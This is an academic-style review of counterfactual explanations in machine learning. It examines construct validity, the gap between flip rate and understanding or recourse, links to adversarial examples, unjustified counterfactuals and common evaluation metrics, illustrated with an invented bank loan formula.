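# Construct Validity and Limitations of Research on Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning

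## Counterfactual explanations, recourse and construct validity

A counterfactual explanation states how an input would have to differ for a machine-learning model to give a different output. The model is usually a classifier, which has learned from past cases to sort new ones into groups such as "approve" and "refuse", and the input is a set of facts about one person. In a standard example, a bank tells a rejected applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been $5,000 higher. Much of the appeal of such an explanation is that it leaves out the inner workings of the model, which can contain millions of interacting numbers that mean nothing to an applicant.

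Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, trace counterfactual explanations to a 2014 article by Foster Provost and David Martens, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper. The article looked for the words on a web page whose removal would stop a classifier from labelling the page as adult content. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, then applied the idea to tables of personal data. In their reading, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation contains no binding right to an explanation, and they wanted explanations that a bank could give without disclosing its model. These explanations were meant to help a person understand why a decision was made, give them grounds to contest it, and show what could change to get a better decision next time.

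That last aim has since become its own field, called algorithmic recourse. Recourse is a person's ability to turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one by acting, but researchers also use the word for the advice meant to enable this. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) collects definitions of recourse as a set of changes a person can undertake, an ability to get a desired outcome from a fixed model, and a systematic process of reversing decisions by algorithms and bureaucracies. Using one word for both the advice and the ability is a problem because a computer can produce a set of changes without establishing that the person is able to get the desired outcome.

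The term "counterfactual" also needs care, because statisticians used it first and in a different sense. Shmueli and colleagues distinguish the two uses. In causal inference, a researcher fixes an intervention and estimates its effect on an outcome in the world, such as the effect of race on the chance of an interview. In explanation, the researcher fixes the output and searches for an input that produces it. For example, a model that rejected an applicant might have predicted "invite" if the résumé had listed Python. That statement describes only the model, and the correlations the model learned from its training data may not match the causes outside it.

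### The loan example

A small invented bank makes the rest easier to check by hand. It computes

$$\text{score} = 0.1 \times \text{income in \$1,000s} + 0.2 \times \text{years in job} - 0.5 \times \text{credit cards}$$

and approves anyone with a score of 5 or more. An applicant earns $45,000, has spent five years in her job and holds two credit cards, which can be written (45, 5, 2). Her score is 4.5 + 1.0 − 1.0 = 4.5, and the bank refuses her.

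Raising the applicant's income to $50,000, with everything else unchanged, brings her score to exactly 5.0 (counterfactual A). Removing one credit card instead also brings it to 5.0 (counterfactual B). So would another two and a half years in her job, or $2,500 more income combined with fifteen more months in the job. Since several counterfactuals exist for this applicant, a person or a piece of software has to choose among them.

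### Searching for a near counterfactual

Wachter and colleagues pick by distance. They borrow from philosophy the notion of a closest possible world, and look for the smallest change to the input that yields the wanted output. Write $x$ for the original input, $x'$ for a candidate, $f(x')$ for the model's output on that candidate and $y'$ for the target output. The search solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x').$$

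The squared term is a prediction loss, which shrinks as the output nears the target, and $d(x,x')$ is the distance from the original. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the loss relative to the distance. In practice, the software solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$, and solves again until the output is close enough to the target.

For the distance they propose

$$d(x,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k},$$

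where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$. To get it, find the median of the feature over everyone in the data, note how far each person lies from that median, and take the median of those gaps. Dividing by it puts dollars, years and cards on a common footing, and a few extreme borrowers hardly disturb it.

Suppose the median absolute deviations at the bank are $10,000 of income, four years and one card. Counterfactual A then lies at a distance of 5/10 = 0.5, the extra two and a half years at 2.5/4 = 0.625, and counterfactual B at 1. The search moves toward A because it is closest. With $\lambda$ at 1 it stays at the starting point, since the loss never falls by more than the distance grows. With $\lambda$ at 10 it returns an income of $49,500 and a score of 4.95, and at 100 an income of $49,950 and a score of 4.995. The score approaches 5 from below as $\lambda$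 increases, so a programmer has to round up or aim slightly above the threshold. Otherwise the "counterfactual" will describe someone the bank would also refuse.

If the same applicant lived in a town where incomes were closer together, with a median absolute deviation of $4,000, and card holdings were further apart, with a median absolute deviation of 2, the distance would be 1.25 for A and 0.5 for B. She would then get B, even though only her neighbours had changed and the bank's formula was the same.

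The form of the distance matters as much as the weights. Adding up absolute differences tends to concentrate the change in a few features, and a counterfactual with fewer changed features is called sparser. If the bank had minimised the plain sum of squared differences, the answer would have been $167 more income, four more months in the job and five sixths of a credit card fewer. Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with real data. They trained a small neural network (941 weights) to predict law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race, coded as 0 or 1, then searched for changes that would have given each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search returned race values of 0.3, 0.9 and −1.0. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, it returned impossible grade-point averages of 8.4 and −1.6. Dividing each feature by a measure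 of its spread brought the grades back into range.

They call their weighted distance a sensible first choice, to be refined for the subject and the task, which seems right. They also write that changing few variables makes a counterfactual much easier to communicate and comprehend. That may well be true, but it is a claim about readers, and their experiments included no readers. The mathematics keeps the number of changed features small, which is different from making a counterfactual comprehensible, and psychologists have a vocabulary for the inference from the first to the second.

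### Constructs, proxies and validity

The vocabulary of construct validity goes back to *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which discusses how to defend a test of something like anxiety when there is no universally accepted measure of it. One hypothetical example is a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The correlation and the conditions of the study are enough to support using the test to predict sweating. Rival explanations become relevant only when someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety. The test might instead measure academic ambition, in which case a threat to the students' money should produce a different pattern, and ruling out such explanations requires further evidence.

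A construct, in their sense, is a postulated attribute of people that a researcher assumes to show up in test performance. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought the idea to computer science in *Measurement and Fairness* and found that people there routinely confuse a construct with its proxy, the observable quantity that a researcher uses in its place. Income is a common proxy for socioeconomic status, but it misrepresents the status of an artist with a large fortune and small earnings. Proxies can do harm when institutions act on them. Jacobs and Wallach describe American health systems that chose patients for extra care by predicting their costs, assuming that costs reflected need. Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different past costs because they had different access to care, and in one model that researchers analysed, only 18% of the selected patients were Black.

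The easier of two questions about any such measurement is how reliable it is, meaning how consistent its results are when it is repeated under conditions that differ only in ways that should not matter. Jacobs and Wallach cite a respected New York teacher whom a statistical model rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Counterfactual searches can be unreliable too. Wachter and colleagues start theirs from several random points and keep the best result, because a single run may get stuck on a worse one. A bank that used too few starting points might send the same applicant different explanations on different days.

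Construct validity is harder to establish than reliability. It is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a measurement as a measurement of the intended construct. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) explains that random error reduces reliability, while systematic error, which recurs in every measurement, reduces validity. Repeating a measurement therefore cannot fix poor validity. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested seven language models as graders of whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence. The graders were consistent but measured something other than the intended construct. They kept their verdict about 94% of the time when an edit left the substance of a claim unchanged, but when an edit changed the substance so that the verdict should change, they changed it in only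 32% of cases.

Cronbach and Meehl also argue that one validates a principle for making inferences from a test, not the test itself, so a single score can support one conclusion and fail to support another. Most of the later argument about explanations depends on this point. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the instrument, the theory that led to the prediction, or the way the study tested it. In one of their examples, psychologists had measured empathy by how well a judge could predict another person's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis then showed that the scores depended on several of the judge's general habits in perceiving anybody, so a good score was no evidence of insight into the particular person. Researchers on explanations often measure understanding of a model by how well people predict its outputs, and these scores may have a similar problem.

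In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack argues that few researchers have followed the advice on construct validity that Cronbach and Meehl gave in 1955, and that as a result nobody knows how valid many popular psychological measures are.

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. To illustrate them, suppose the bank sends counterfactual A to refused applicants, asks each to rate the sentence "I understand how the bank decides" from 1 to 7, and treats the rating as a measure of understanding.

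| Aspect | Question | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the measurements look plausible? | Applicants who saw A should hardly rate their understanding below those who saw only the word "refused". |
| Content | Does the measurement cover the whole construct, and only that? | The rule has three features and a threshold, yet an applicant who has learned about income alone may still answer 7. |
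| Convergent | Does it agree with established measurements of the same construct? | Applicants who answer 7 should also do well on a sound test of predicting the bank's decisions about other people. |
| Discriminant | Does it stay clear of other constructs? | Ratings should not rise merely because the letter is polite. |
| Predictive | Does it forecast related facts that played no part in the measurement? | Applicants with high ratings should more often notice that the bank has recorded four cards when they hold two. |
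| Hypothesis | Does it bear out substantive expectations about the construct? | Applicants who saw both A and B have met two features of the rule, so they should rate higher than those who saw A. |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the measurements? | A bank that chooses its letters by their ratings may end up sending soothing ones. |

Jacobs and Wallach insist that validity is a matter of degree and needs argument as well as data. They treat face validity, the easiest to obtain, as little more than a quick plausibility check. Under content validity, they include the problem that some constructs are contested. This problem is serious for research on counterfactual explanations, because "understanding a model" could mean knowing which features count, predicting decisions, or being able to spot a mistake. Researchers need not settle which meaning is correct, but they should say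 which one they intend to measure.

They also warn that agreement between measures is weak evidence of validity when the measures share a flaw. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending, counts a new arrest as a new crime. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that do the same, but that agreement would mean little, since all of them miss crimes that don't lead to an arrest and count arrests where no crime took place. Similarly, two computed scores for counterfactuals can agree because both reward small changes, even if neither measures anything about the reader.

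### What "validity" usually means in this literature

Papers on counterfactual methods report a figure called "validity" all the time, and it has almost nothing to do with the above. It is normally the share of generated counterfactuals that change the model's output. "Flip rate" is a better name. Karimi and colleagues write the condition for a single counterfactual as

$$h(x^{\mathrm{CF}}) \neq h(x^{\mathrm{F}}),$$

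where $h$ is the classifier, $x^{\mathrm{F}}$ the actual (factual) input and $x^{\mathrm{CF}}$ the altered one. Counterfactuals A and B both meet it, so a method that produced them would score 100%. To muddy things further, Wachter and colleagues speak of a "valid data point" when they mean an input that could exist, such as a race coded 0 or 1 and not 0.3.

It is sensible to require that a counterfactual flip the model's decision, because telling an applicant they would be approved at $50,000 is false if the model would still refuse them. But this is a weak requirement, and Wachter and colleagues themselves provide the best evidence of that. When the same kind of search is run on photographs, it produces adversarial perturbations, which are barely visible changes that make the classifier assign the picture to an entirely different class. Each one counts as a success by flip rate, but a person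 comparing the two pictures learns almost nothing about why the classifier changed its answer. A paper that reports "100% validity" has shown only that its software found points on the other side of the model's boundary, which is far less than a reader would infer from the way psychologists use the word "validity".

### Two constructs

People usually want a counterfactual either to help them understand the model or to give them recourse. Karimi and colleagues express these aims as two questions from a refused loan applicant. The first, "Why did the bank refuse me?", is about understanding, and they make it more precise by asking what profile would have led to approval. The second, "What can I do to get the loan?", is about recourse, and they refine it to what actions would have led the applicant to have that profile. The remaining aim of Wachter and colleagues, contesting a decision, is largely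 a matter of law, but it also depends on understanding, because an applicant has to know something about the grounds for a refusal to dispute them.

People can act on a counterfactual without understanding the model, or understand the model without being able to act, so evidence of one is not evidence of the other. An applicant who receives counterfactual B can cancel a card and get her loan without learning that income counts. A pensioner with a fixed income and no cards left to cancel might know the bank's formula and still have no way to raise his score. Wachter and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they recommend treating explanations as a means to help people act "rather than merely understand", and when they count it as an advantage that a person can use a counterfactual without grasping the model's internal logic.

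Both constructs lie several inferences away from a flip. To get from "counterfactual A flips the model" to "the applicant understands the model", all of the following have to hold:

1. She reads the sentence as a claim about her own case with years and cards unchanged, and not as, say, a general minimum income of $50,000.
2. She draws a true belief about the model from it, for instance that more income raises the score.
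3. The belief reaches beyond her own case, far enough to tell her what the bank would decide about a colleague, or about herself with a third card. Counterfactual A contains no hint that cards matter.
4. Whatever the researcher records, be it a rating or a quiz score, reflects that belief and not her confidence or her good mood.

The way from the same flip to recourse runs through different country:

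1. She can make the change. Five thousand dollars of extra income is not there for the asking.
2. Her other features stay where the explanation assumed them to be, although a better-paid job, for one, would set her years in the job back to zero.
3. The bank applies the same rule when she comes back. Karimi and colleagues call this the assumption of a stationary world, and note that most advice on recourse relies on it.
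4. The bank approves her in fact. That is acceptance, a favourable decision by the model. Improvement would be a real change in what the model is trying to predict, here her repaying the loan, and acceptance does not guarantee it.

A failure at any step breaks the inference, and a high flip rate is not evidence that any of the steps holds. Researchers have also studied the two questions unevenly. Karimi and colleagues tabulated more than fifty technical papers that offered recourse and found that the vast majority generated explanations of the first kind, an altered profile that the model would have approved. Few recommended actions based on how one feature affects another. Much of what this literature calls recourse therefore describes a successful profile without establishing whether the actual applicant could attain it.

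## What a counterfactual reveals about the model

The simplest rule the applicant could infer from counterfactual A, the approval at $50,000, is that the bank approves anyone who earns at least $50,000. This rule fits everything she has seen, but it is wrong. A man who earns $50,000, has five years in his job and holds four cards, or (50, 5, 4), scores 5.0 + 1.0 − 2.0 = 4.0, and the bank refuses him.

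Counterfactual B exposes the mistake, because it describes an approval at $45,000, which the income rule cannot produce. But other wrong rules survive both A and B:

| Rule | Applicant (45, 5, 2) | A (50, 5, 2) | B (45, 5, 1) | (50, 5, 4) | (45, 10, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's formula | refuse | approve | approve | refuse | approve |
| Income of at least 50 | refuse | approve | refuse | approve | refuse |
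| Income of at least 50, or at most one card | refuse | approve | approve | approve | refuse |
| 0.1 × income − 0.5 × cards of at least 4 | refuse | approve | approve | refuse | refuse |

The formula in the bottom row ignores years in the job. It matches the bank's decisions for everyone with exactly five years of service, so no counterfactual that keeps the applicant's years at five can reveal the difference.

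### One point, several points and a rule

Taken strictly, A describes the model's output at a single point. Together with the refusal, it shows that the output changes somewhere between $45,000 and $50,000 when years and cards stay the same, so income affects the decision for someone in her position. It does not show where in that range the change happens, whether $60,000 would also be enough (a complicated model might refuse again at a higher income), or what the bank does with people who have a different number of cards.

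The applicant can learn a little more from A if it really is the closest counterfactual. With the median absolute deviations used earlier, A is at a distance of 0.5, so the bank must refuse every profile closer to hers than that. One more year of service is a distance of only 0.25, so she could infer that it would not have been enough, even though A doesn't involve length of service. But she would need to know the distance and the deviations, and trust that the search had not stopped at a worse answer, and a sentence about $5,000 more income gives her no way to do either.

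Wachter and colleagues suggest that several diverse counterfactuals may often help more than the closest one. How much they help depends on what the reader already knows about the form of the rule. The applicant might also receive a counterfactual C, with seven and a half years in the job and everything else unchanged. If she knows that the bank adds up weighted features, and that A, B and C all sit exactly on the threshold, she can deduce that $5,000 of income adds as much to her score as two and a half more years of service or one card fewer. She then has the bank's whole formula, up to the choice of units. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) notes that counterfactuals can reveal enough for people to steal or game a proprietary model.

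Without the assumption that the model is a weighted sum, the same three points show very little about how it treats other profiles, since it could make an exception for any profile that nobody has asked about. Much of what the applicant knows about the model's general behavior comes from that assumption. Nobody can assume anything so simple about a large neural network.

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, define two kinds of reason that capture the difference between a point and a rule. A set of new feature values is a "credulous" reason if putting those values into one person's input changes the output. It is a "sceptical" reason if every input containing those values gets a different output from that person's, whatever the other features are. An income of $50,000 is a credulous reason for the applicant but not a sceptical one, as the man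 with four cards shows. An income of $55,000 together with one card is sceptical, because the score is then at least 5.5 − 0.5 = 5.0, even for someone on their first day at work. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can guarantee a sceptical reason for every input, whereas a credulous one always exists. They also show that nearly all existing methods belong to the credulous family, so most software is not designed to find the general rule that a reader might take from its output.

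### How much a true counterfactual explains

*Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (White and Garcez, 2021) argues that counterfactuals of this kind fail as explanations unless an equation accompanies them. The paper takes its standard from the philosopher James Woodward. In his account, an explanation needs a generalisation that relates changes in the causes to changes in the effect, and so can answer a range of questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The bank's formula is such a generalisation, while Counterfactual A answers only one of these questions.

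A counterfactual leaves out the relative importance of the causes of a decision, the shape of each one's effect and the interactions between them. White and Garcez give the example of Mr Jones, whose application a bank refuses at an income of $32,000 but would have approved at $35,000. His salary might have had no effect on the model's decision until it reached exactly $35,000, or $34,000 might have been enough if he had also enrolled on an MBA. The counterfactual is consistent with both possibilities.

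The CLEAR method fits an equation to the model's outputs for inputs similar to one person's, and reports counterfactuals alongside it. In one example, a neural network gave a person a 0.26 probability of earning more than $50,000. Changing the person's marital status to married raised the network's output to 0.57, while CLEAR's equation estimated 0.61. CLEAR reports this 0.04 error, so a reader can judge how far to trust the equation, at least near that counterfactual.

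Under Woodward's theory, a single counterfactual can reveal more than this suggests. He counts a feature as a direct cause of an output if some change to it, with all the other features held fixed, would change the output. Counterfactual A describes such a change, so the applicant who reads it learns one direct cause of her refusal.

The evidence is weaker when a counterfactual changes several features at once, because it shows only that the changes together make a difference, and some of them may have no effect. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, describes an alternative that is close to a loan applicant, but not the closest, and that also changes her gender from female to male. Gender will seem to her to be a cause, even if it has no effect on the model's output.

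A correct counterfactual can still leave out some causes of a decision. Cards are as much a cause of the applicant's refusal as income is, but a search for the nearest point omits them only because B is further away. This may not matter to someone who only wants the loan, but someone who wants to contest the refusal needs to know all the causes, because the objectionable feature may be one the search left out.

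Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, tries to say when simplification becomes a fault. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that gas particles never interact, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions hardly affect the result, so leaving them out helps physicists see what does. Sullivan contrasts this with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, which saved computing time by tracking deposits from roads for only five kilometres but deposits from farms much further. That put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the distortion was later removed. Sullivan borrows a "minimalist" view of idealisation from the philosopher Michael Strevens, on which the gas law is acceptable because it distorts only things that make no difference.

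In her framework, a researcher examines an explanation method in stages, asking what purpose the explanation has, which practice of simplification it follows and why that practice is suitable, what rule would test whether the simplification has worked, and whether the text users see fits the original purpose. A mismatch anywhere counts as a failure.

Defenders of counterfactuals argue that these explanations cannot be false because they come from the model itself. Sullivan replies that someone still has to select a few counterfactuals from a great many, and that the selection relies on a view about which features make the difference. One of her candidate rules tests such a view directly by removing the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checking whether the model's decision stays the same.

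Counterfactual A leaves out years and cards. Without the term for years, the applicant's score is 3.5 and the bank still refuses her, so that omission passes the test. Without the term for cards, her score is 5.5 and the bank approves her, so that omission fails. But the result depends on what "remove" means. If the test changed her two cards to three, perhaps a typical number, instead of none, the bank would still refuse her and the omission of cards would pass.

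Sullivan knew of no experimental test that captured this rule, so her conclusion that failure is widespread comes from conceptual analysis. It also assumes, as a working hypothesis, that explanation methods aim at minimalist simplification. Her point about purpose is harder to dispute. If a model refuses someone mainly because of their age, a search for things they can change has to skip age and recommend something else. That recommendation is legitimate as advice, but it becomes deceptive when the letter presents it as the reason for the refusal.

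A defender can reply that White and Garcez, and to some extent Sullivan, ask too much. People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and they expect a selection of causes, not all of them. The applicant wants to know what would have been enough for an approval in her case, and A gives her a true answer. Even White and Garcez accept that a bank customer may want to know only which features most affected the prediction, and that their own equations can be too complex for anyone without technical training.

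This reply seems good, but anyone who defends counterfactuals as answers to a narrow question can no longer offer them as evidence that a person understands the model. Readers may also apply the answer beyond that question. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* notes that people tend to generalise from an explanation of a single data point to unseen and possibly unrelated cases, and may become overconfident as a result. A bank could at least state in its letter what the counterfactual covers, including what it holds fixed.

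### Why the same search produces adversarial examples

So far the features have been things like income, which mean something to the reader. On images, the same search often produces the adversarial perturbations mentioned earlier. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples: the model's output has flipped, but the true class has not changed. A person sees a handwritten 0 with a few stray dots around it, and the classifier reads a 5. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, write the search for a counterfactual and the search for an adversarial example as one problem:

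$$\arg\min_{x'}\ d(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y' \neq y.$$

Here $y$ is the model's original output and $y'$ is the new one. The formula does not include the true class of $x'$, so a search that starts from a 0 can meet the condition with either a real 5 or a 0 that the model mistakes for a 5. It returns whichever is nearer.

For images, a misclassified input is usually nearer than a real example of another class. Freiesleben attributes this to the size of the input space. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features, and the training pictures occupy only a tiny part of the space of all possible pictures. Real zeros and real fives lie far apart in that space, so the nearest input with a different label is likely to be unlike the training data. The model's outputs are unreliable for such inputs.

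Small changes also add up over many features. If a linear score gave each of the 784 pixels a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, shifting every pixel by 0.01 in the favourable direction would move the score by 0.78 without visibly changing any single pixel. The invented bank's model has only three features, too few for this to happen.

Researchers disagree about why adversarial examples exist. According to Freiesleben, some blame the linearity of many models, while others place these examples in regions of low probability. In his account, Ilyas and colleagues trace them to fragile patterns in the training data that predict the class well but that people do not use. If that is right, an adversarial example is quite informative about the model, because it contains a pattern the model relies on, even though no person can read it in that form.

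Wachter and colleagues argued that adversarial examples fail to explain because they use poor distance measures, which spread the change over many features, and because they describe impossible worlds. Browne and Swift reject both reasons. Other researchers had found that, for most images, changing a single pixel is enough to make a network assign at least one wrong class. That change is as sparse as possible and often visible, but it explains nothing. Adversarial images can also exist in the real world, since they still fool networks after being printed and photographed with a cheap camera.

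According to Browne and Swift, the two differ in the meaning of their features. A person can make sense of "income" and even of "race", though they may object to its use, but not of the redness of one pixel. Browne and Swift imagine a better explanation for images that refers to units inside the network, such as that the network would have labelled this building a car if the unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active. This would require units with clear meanings, and the evidence they had in 2020 was mixed. One unit responded to many kinds of sports balls, while another responded to cats, foxes and cars.

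Freiesleben argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are different objects, because a model must misclassify an adversarial example but may classify a counterfactual correctly or incorrectly. He imagines a classifier that is always right. It would have no adversarial examples, but one could still find a counterfactual by searching for the nearest input with a different label. For an image of a 3, this might be a similar-looking 9.

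He also notes a smaller difference, that a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original input, whereas an attacker can use an input somewhat further away. Against Browne and Swift, he points out that researchers have built adversarial examples for tabular data by asking experts which features are irrelevant to the decision and then altering those features. In his own example, a loan applicant claims two more pets than she has, and the bank's model approves her.

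The case of the perfect classifier shows that Freiesleben is right about the definition, but Browne and Swift better explain why a person learns something from one altered input and nothing from another. Freiesleben's criterion is also difficult to apply to loans. To find out whether counterfactual A is adversarial, someone would need to know the correct decision for a customer with (50, 5, 2). If that depends on whether she would repay, there may be no such customer to observe, and Freiesleben acknowledges that some inputs have no true label.

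Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples share more than a general formula. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identified conditions under which popular methods for generating the two are equivalent. They also derived upper limits on how far apart the methods' solutions can be, and checked these limits on several real datasets. A counterfactual may therefore reflect only a quirk of the model, even when the data's columns have meaningful names.

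### Counterfactuals with no data behind them

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, looked for unjustified counterfactuals in tables with few features. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example and the model gives the same output along the whole path. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated region where the model gives the wanted output but there is no correctly classified training example with that output.

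Pockets like this occur in very simple models. Laugel and colleagues trained a forest of three decision trees on 70% of a toy dataset with two interlocking half-moons. It classified 98% of the remaining points correctly, but it labelled a small square near one blue point red, even though the square contained no red training points. High test accuracy doesn't rule out such pockets, because test points rarely fall into them. A search for the nearest change of output will still find a pocket if it is close to the point being explained.

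To measure the risk for a given input $x$, they find the nearest correctly classified training example of another class and draw a ball around $x$ that just reaches it. They fill the ball with random points, ask the model to label them, and keep those that get the other label. A clustering algorithm then links points that lie within a small distance of one another. Points linked to the training example count as justified. For the rest, the procedure widens the search ring by ring, in case they connect to some other training example further out. With $n_J$ justified and $n_U$ unjustified points from the original ball, the risk is

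$$R_x = \frac{n_U}{n_U + n_J}.$$

The procedure is random, so they average the results over ten runs for each input. They report that the risk was quite high for several datasets, and that most of the leading methods did not distinguish justified from unjustified counterfactuals. The measure is somewhat imprecise, because the procedure misses small regions if it uses too few random points, and joins regions that the model separates if the linking distance is too large.

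*Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) attributes the problem to overfitting and excessive generalisation by the classifier, which a search cannot detect without access to the training data.

An unjustified counterfactual is still true of the model. If a bank used the forest of three trees, it would approve an applicant who landed in the pocket. But the counterfactual is not evidence of a regularity in past cases, or of what a slightly different model would decide. Laugel and colleagues give the example of a physician whose diagnostic tool offers an explanation that no existing medical case supports. Such an explanation doesn't help the physician understand patients, because it describes an accident of training.

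Their condition is easy to meet, though. The invented bank approves one connected region of profiles, so a single correctly approved customer in its data would justify every possible counterfactual, including one with an income of $10 million.

### Ten methods, ten explanations

Even when every counterfactual is true and justified, the choice of method affects which explanation a person receives. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) lists the widely varying explanations that ten counterfactual algorithms produced for one applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One example is not enough to establish how common such disagreement is, but *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) cites empirical studies in which methods gave widely different results, particularly when they optimised different measures of quality.

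In the invented bank example, this happens without any error. A method that minimises the weighted distance returns A. One that minimises squared differences changes all three features a little. One that looks for the most similar existing customer with an approval might return (52, 8, 1), if that person is in the files, and the applicant might then infer that all three features counted against her. These results are compatible because each is one sufficient change, and there can be others.

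This kind of disagreement is harmless to a data scientist who is debugging a model and can look at all ten answers. It is a problem for an applicant who receives one letter, because the features it names depend partly on the bank's choice of software, and she cannot separate that influence from the model's behaviour. Whoever picks the method or the counterfactual can also manipulate the explanation by choosing whichever suits them.

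User studies have a similar problem. If people form correct beliefs about a model after reading counterfactuals from one method, the result is evidence about the counterfactuals that method selects. A further study would be needed to show that counterfactuals in general lead to correct beliefs.

### When realism hides the model

One remedy for adversarial and unjustified counterfactuals is to require that the altered input look like real data, a property researchers call plausibility and measure with several computed scores. Many methods achieve it with a surrogate, a second model that learns what realistic inputs look like and restricts the search to them. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* that this remedy can defeat the purpose, because the realism may come from the surrogate and not from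 the model being explained.

They trained a simple neural network to recognise handwritten digits with over 90% accuracy, then used three methods to turn an image of a 9 into a 7. Wachter and colleagues' method produced an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9. A method that searches for inputs on which the network is confident produced something like an adversarial example. REVISE, which uses a surrogate, produced an image that looked much more like a 7. The network assigned a very high probability of "seven" to all three images.

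The network classifies all three pictures as sevens, although no person would call the first two sevens. Someone who saw only the last picture would conclude that the network has learned what a seven looks like. Flip rate cannot distinguish the three pictures, because all of them flip the output.

Altmeyer and colleagues therefore distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. A plausible counterfactual looks like a draw from the real examples of the target class. A faithful one looks like a draw from what the model has learned about that class. To find out what the model has learned, they start from random inputs and repeatedly nudge them, with some noise, towards inputs that the model scores more highly for the target class. This yields a set of samples $\widehat{X}$, and the unfaithfulness of a counterfactual $x'$ is its average distance from them:

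$$\text{unfaithfulness}(x') = \frac{1}{|\widehat{X}|}\sum_{x \in \widehat{X}} \mathrm{dist}(x',x).$$

Altmeyer and colleagues' method, ECCCo, searches for counterfactuals that flip the output with small changes to the input, that the model scores as typical of the target class, and for which the model's uncertainty is low. When the target class is the digit seven, the result should look like a seven only if the model has learned realistic sevens, so a wrong-looking result is useful evidence about the model. They report that, for models whose gradients the software can access, ECCCo reached state-of-the-art performance without a surrogate.

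The distinction is convincing, but the measure captures only one kind of faithfulness to a model. In the invented bank example, the nudging would push the samples towards ever higher incomes, longer service and fewer cards, because the score keeps rising in those directions. Counterfactual A would lie far from these samples and count as unfaithful, although it describes exactly where the bank's decision changes for this applicant. A low value on this measure is evidence that a counterfactual resembles the customers the model scores highest, but it does not show where the boundary lies that she has to cross.

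## How explanations are scored by computer

Researchers who propose a new method for generating counterfactuals mostly test it with scores computed from only the model, the data and the counterfactuals. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) observes that such studies generally show the new method beating earlier ones on selected measures. The same few measures recur across papers, and each is a proxy for a quality that somebody wants in an explanation.

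### The usual scores

The first is flip rate. For $N$ refused applicants with counterfactuals $x'_i$ and a wanted output $y'$, it is

$$V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[f(x'_i)=y'\bigr],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Many methods have such high flip rates that the score hardly separates one from another. Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026), in *Recourse Bench*, tested 27 recourse methods under shared conditions. With a linear model of the COMPAS data, 18 of the 22 methods that produced results flipped every case.

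Proximity is a distance, and papers differ over which one. *Recourse Bench* uses the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) adds up absolute differences. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2023), in *counterfactuals*, use the Gower distance, which can handle numbers and categories together:

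$$d_G(x,x')=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p}\delta_j,\qquad \delta_j=\begin{cases}|x_j-x'_j|/R_j & \text{for a number}\\ \mathbf{1}[x_j\neq x'_j] & \text{for a category.}\end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is the number of features and $R_j$ is the difference between the largest and smallest values of feature $j$ in the data. Ahmed and colleagues interpret proximity as the overall cost of the recommended changes.

Sparsity is the number of changed features, $\sum_j \mathbf{1}[x_j\neq x'_j]$. The belief that fewer changes are easier to understand comes, according to *NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2022), from psychological research in which people could process only five to nine pieces of information at once. That finding is a reason to avoid explanations with twenty changes, but not to prefer one change to three.

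Plausibility, as a computed score, is closeness to the training data. A common version averages the distance from the counterfactual to its $k$ nearest training examples $z_1,\dots,z_k$:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lVert x'-z_j\rVert .$$

*CEL* (2026), a software library and benchmark, fits a model of how the data are distributed and reports how probable the counterfactual is under that model. Other papers train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. The worse the reconstruction, the less the input resembles the training data.

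When a method returns several counterfactuals $c_1,\dots,c_m$ for one person, a diversity score measures how far apart they are, for instance by averaging over all pairs:

$$\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lVert c_i-c_j\rVert_1 .$$

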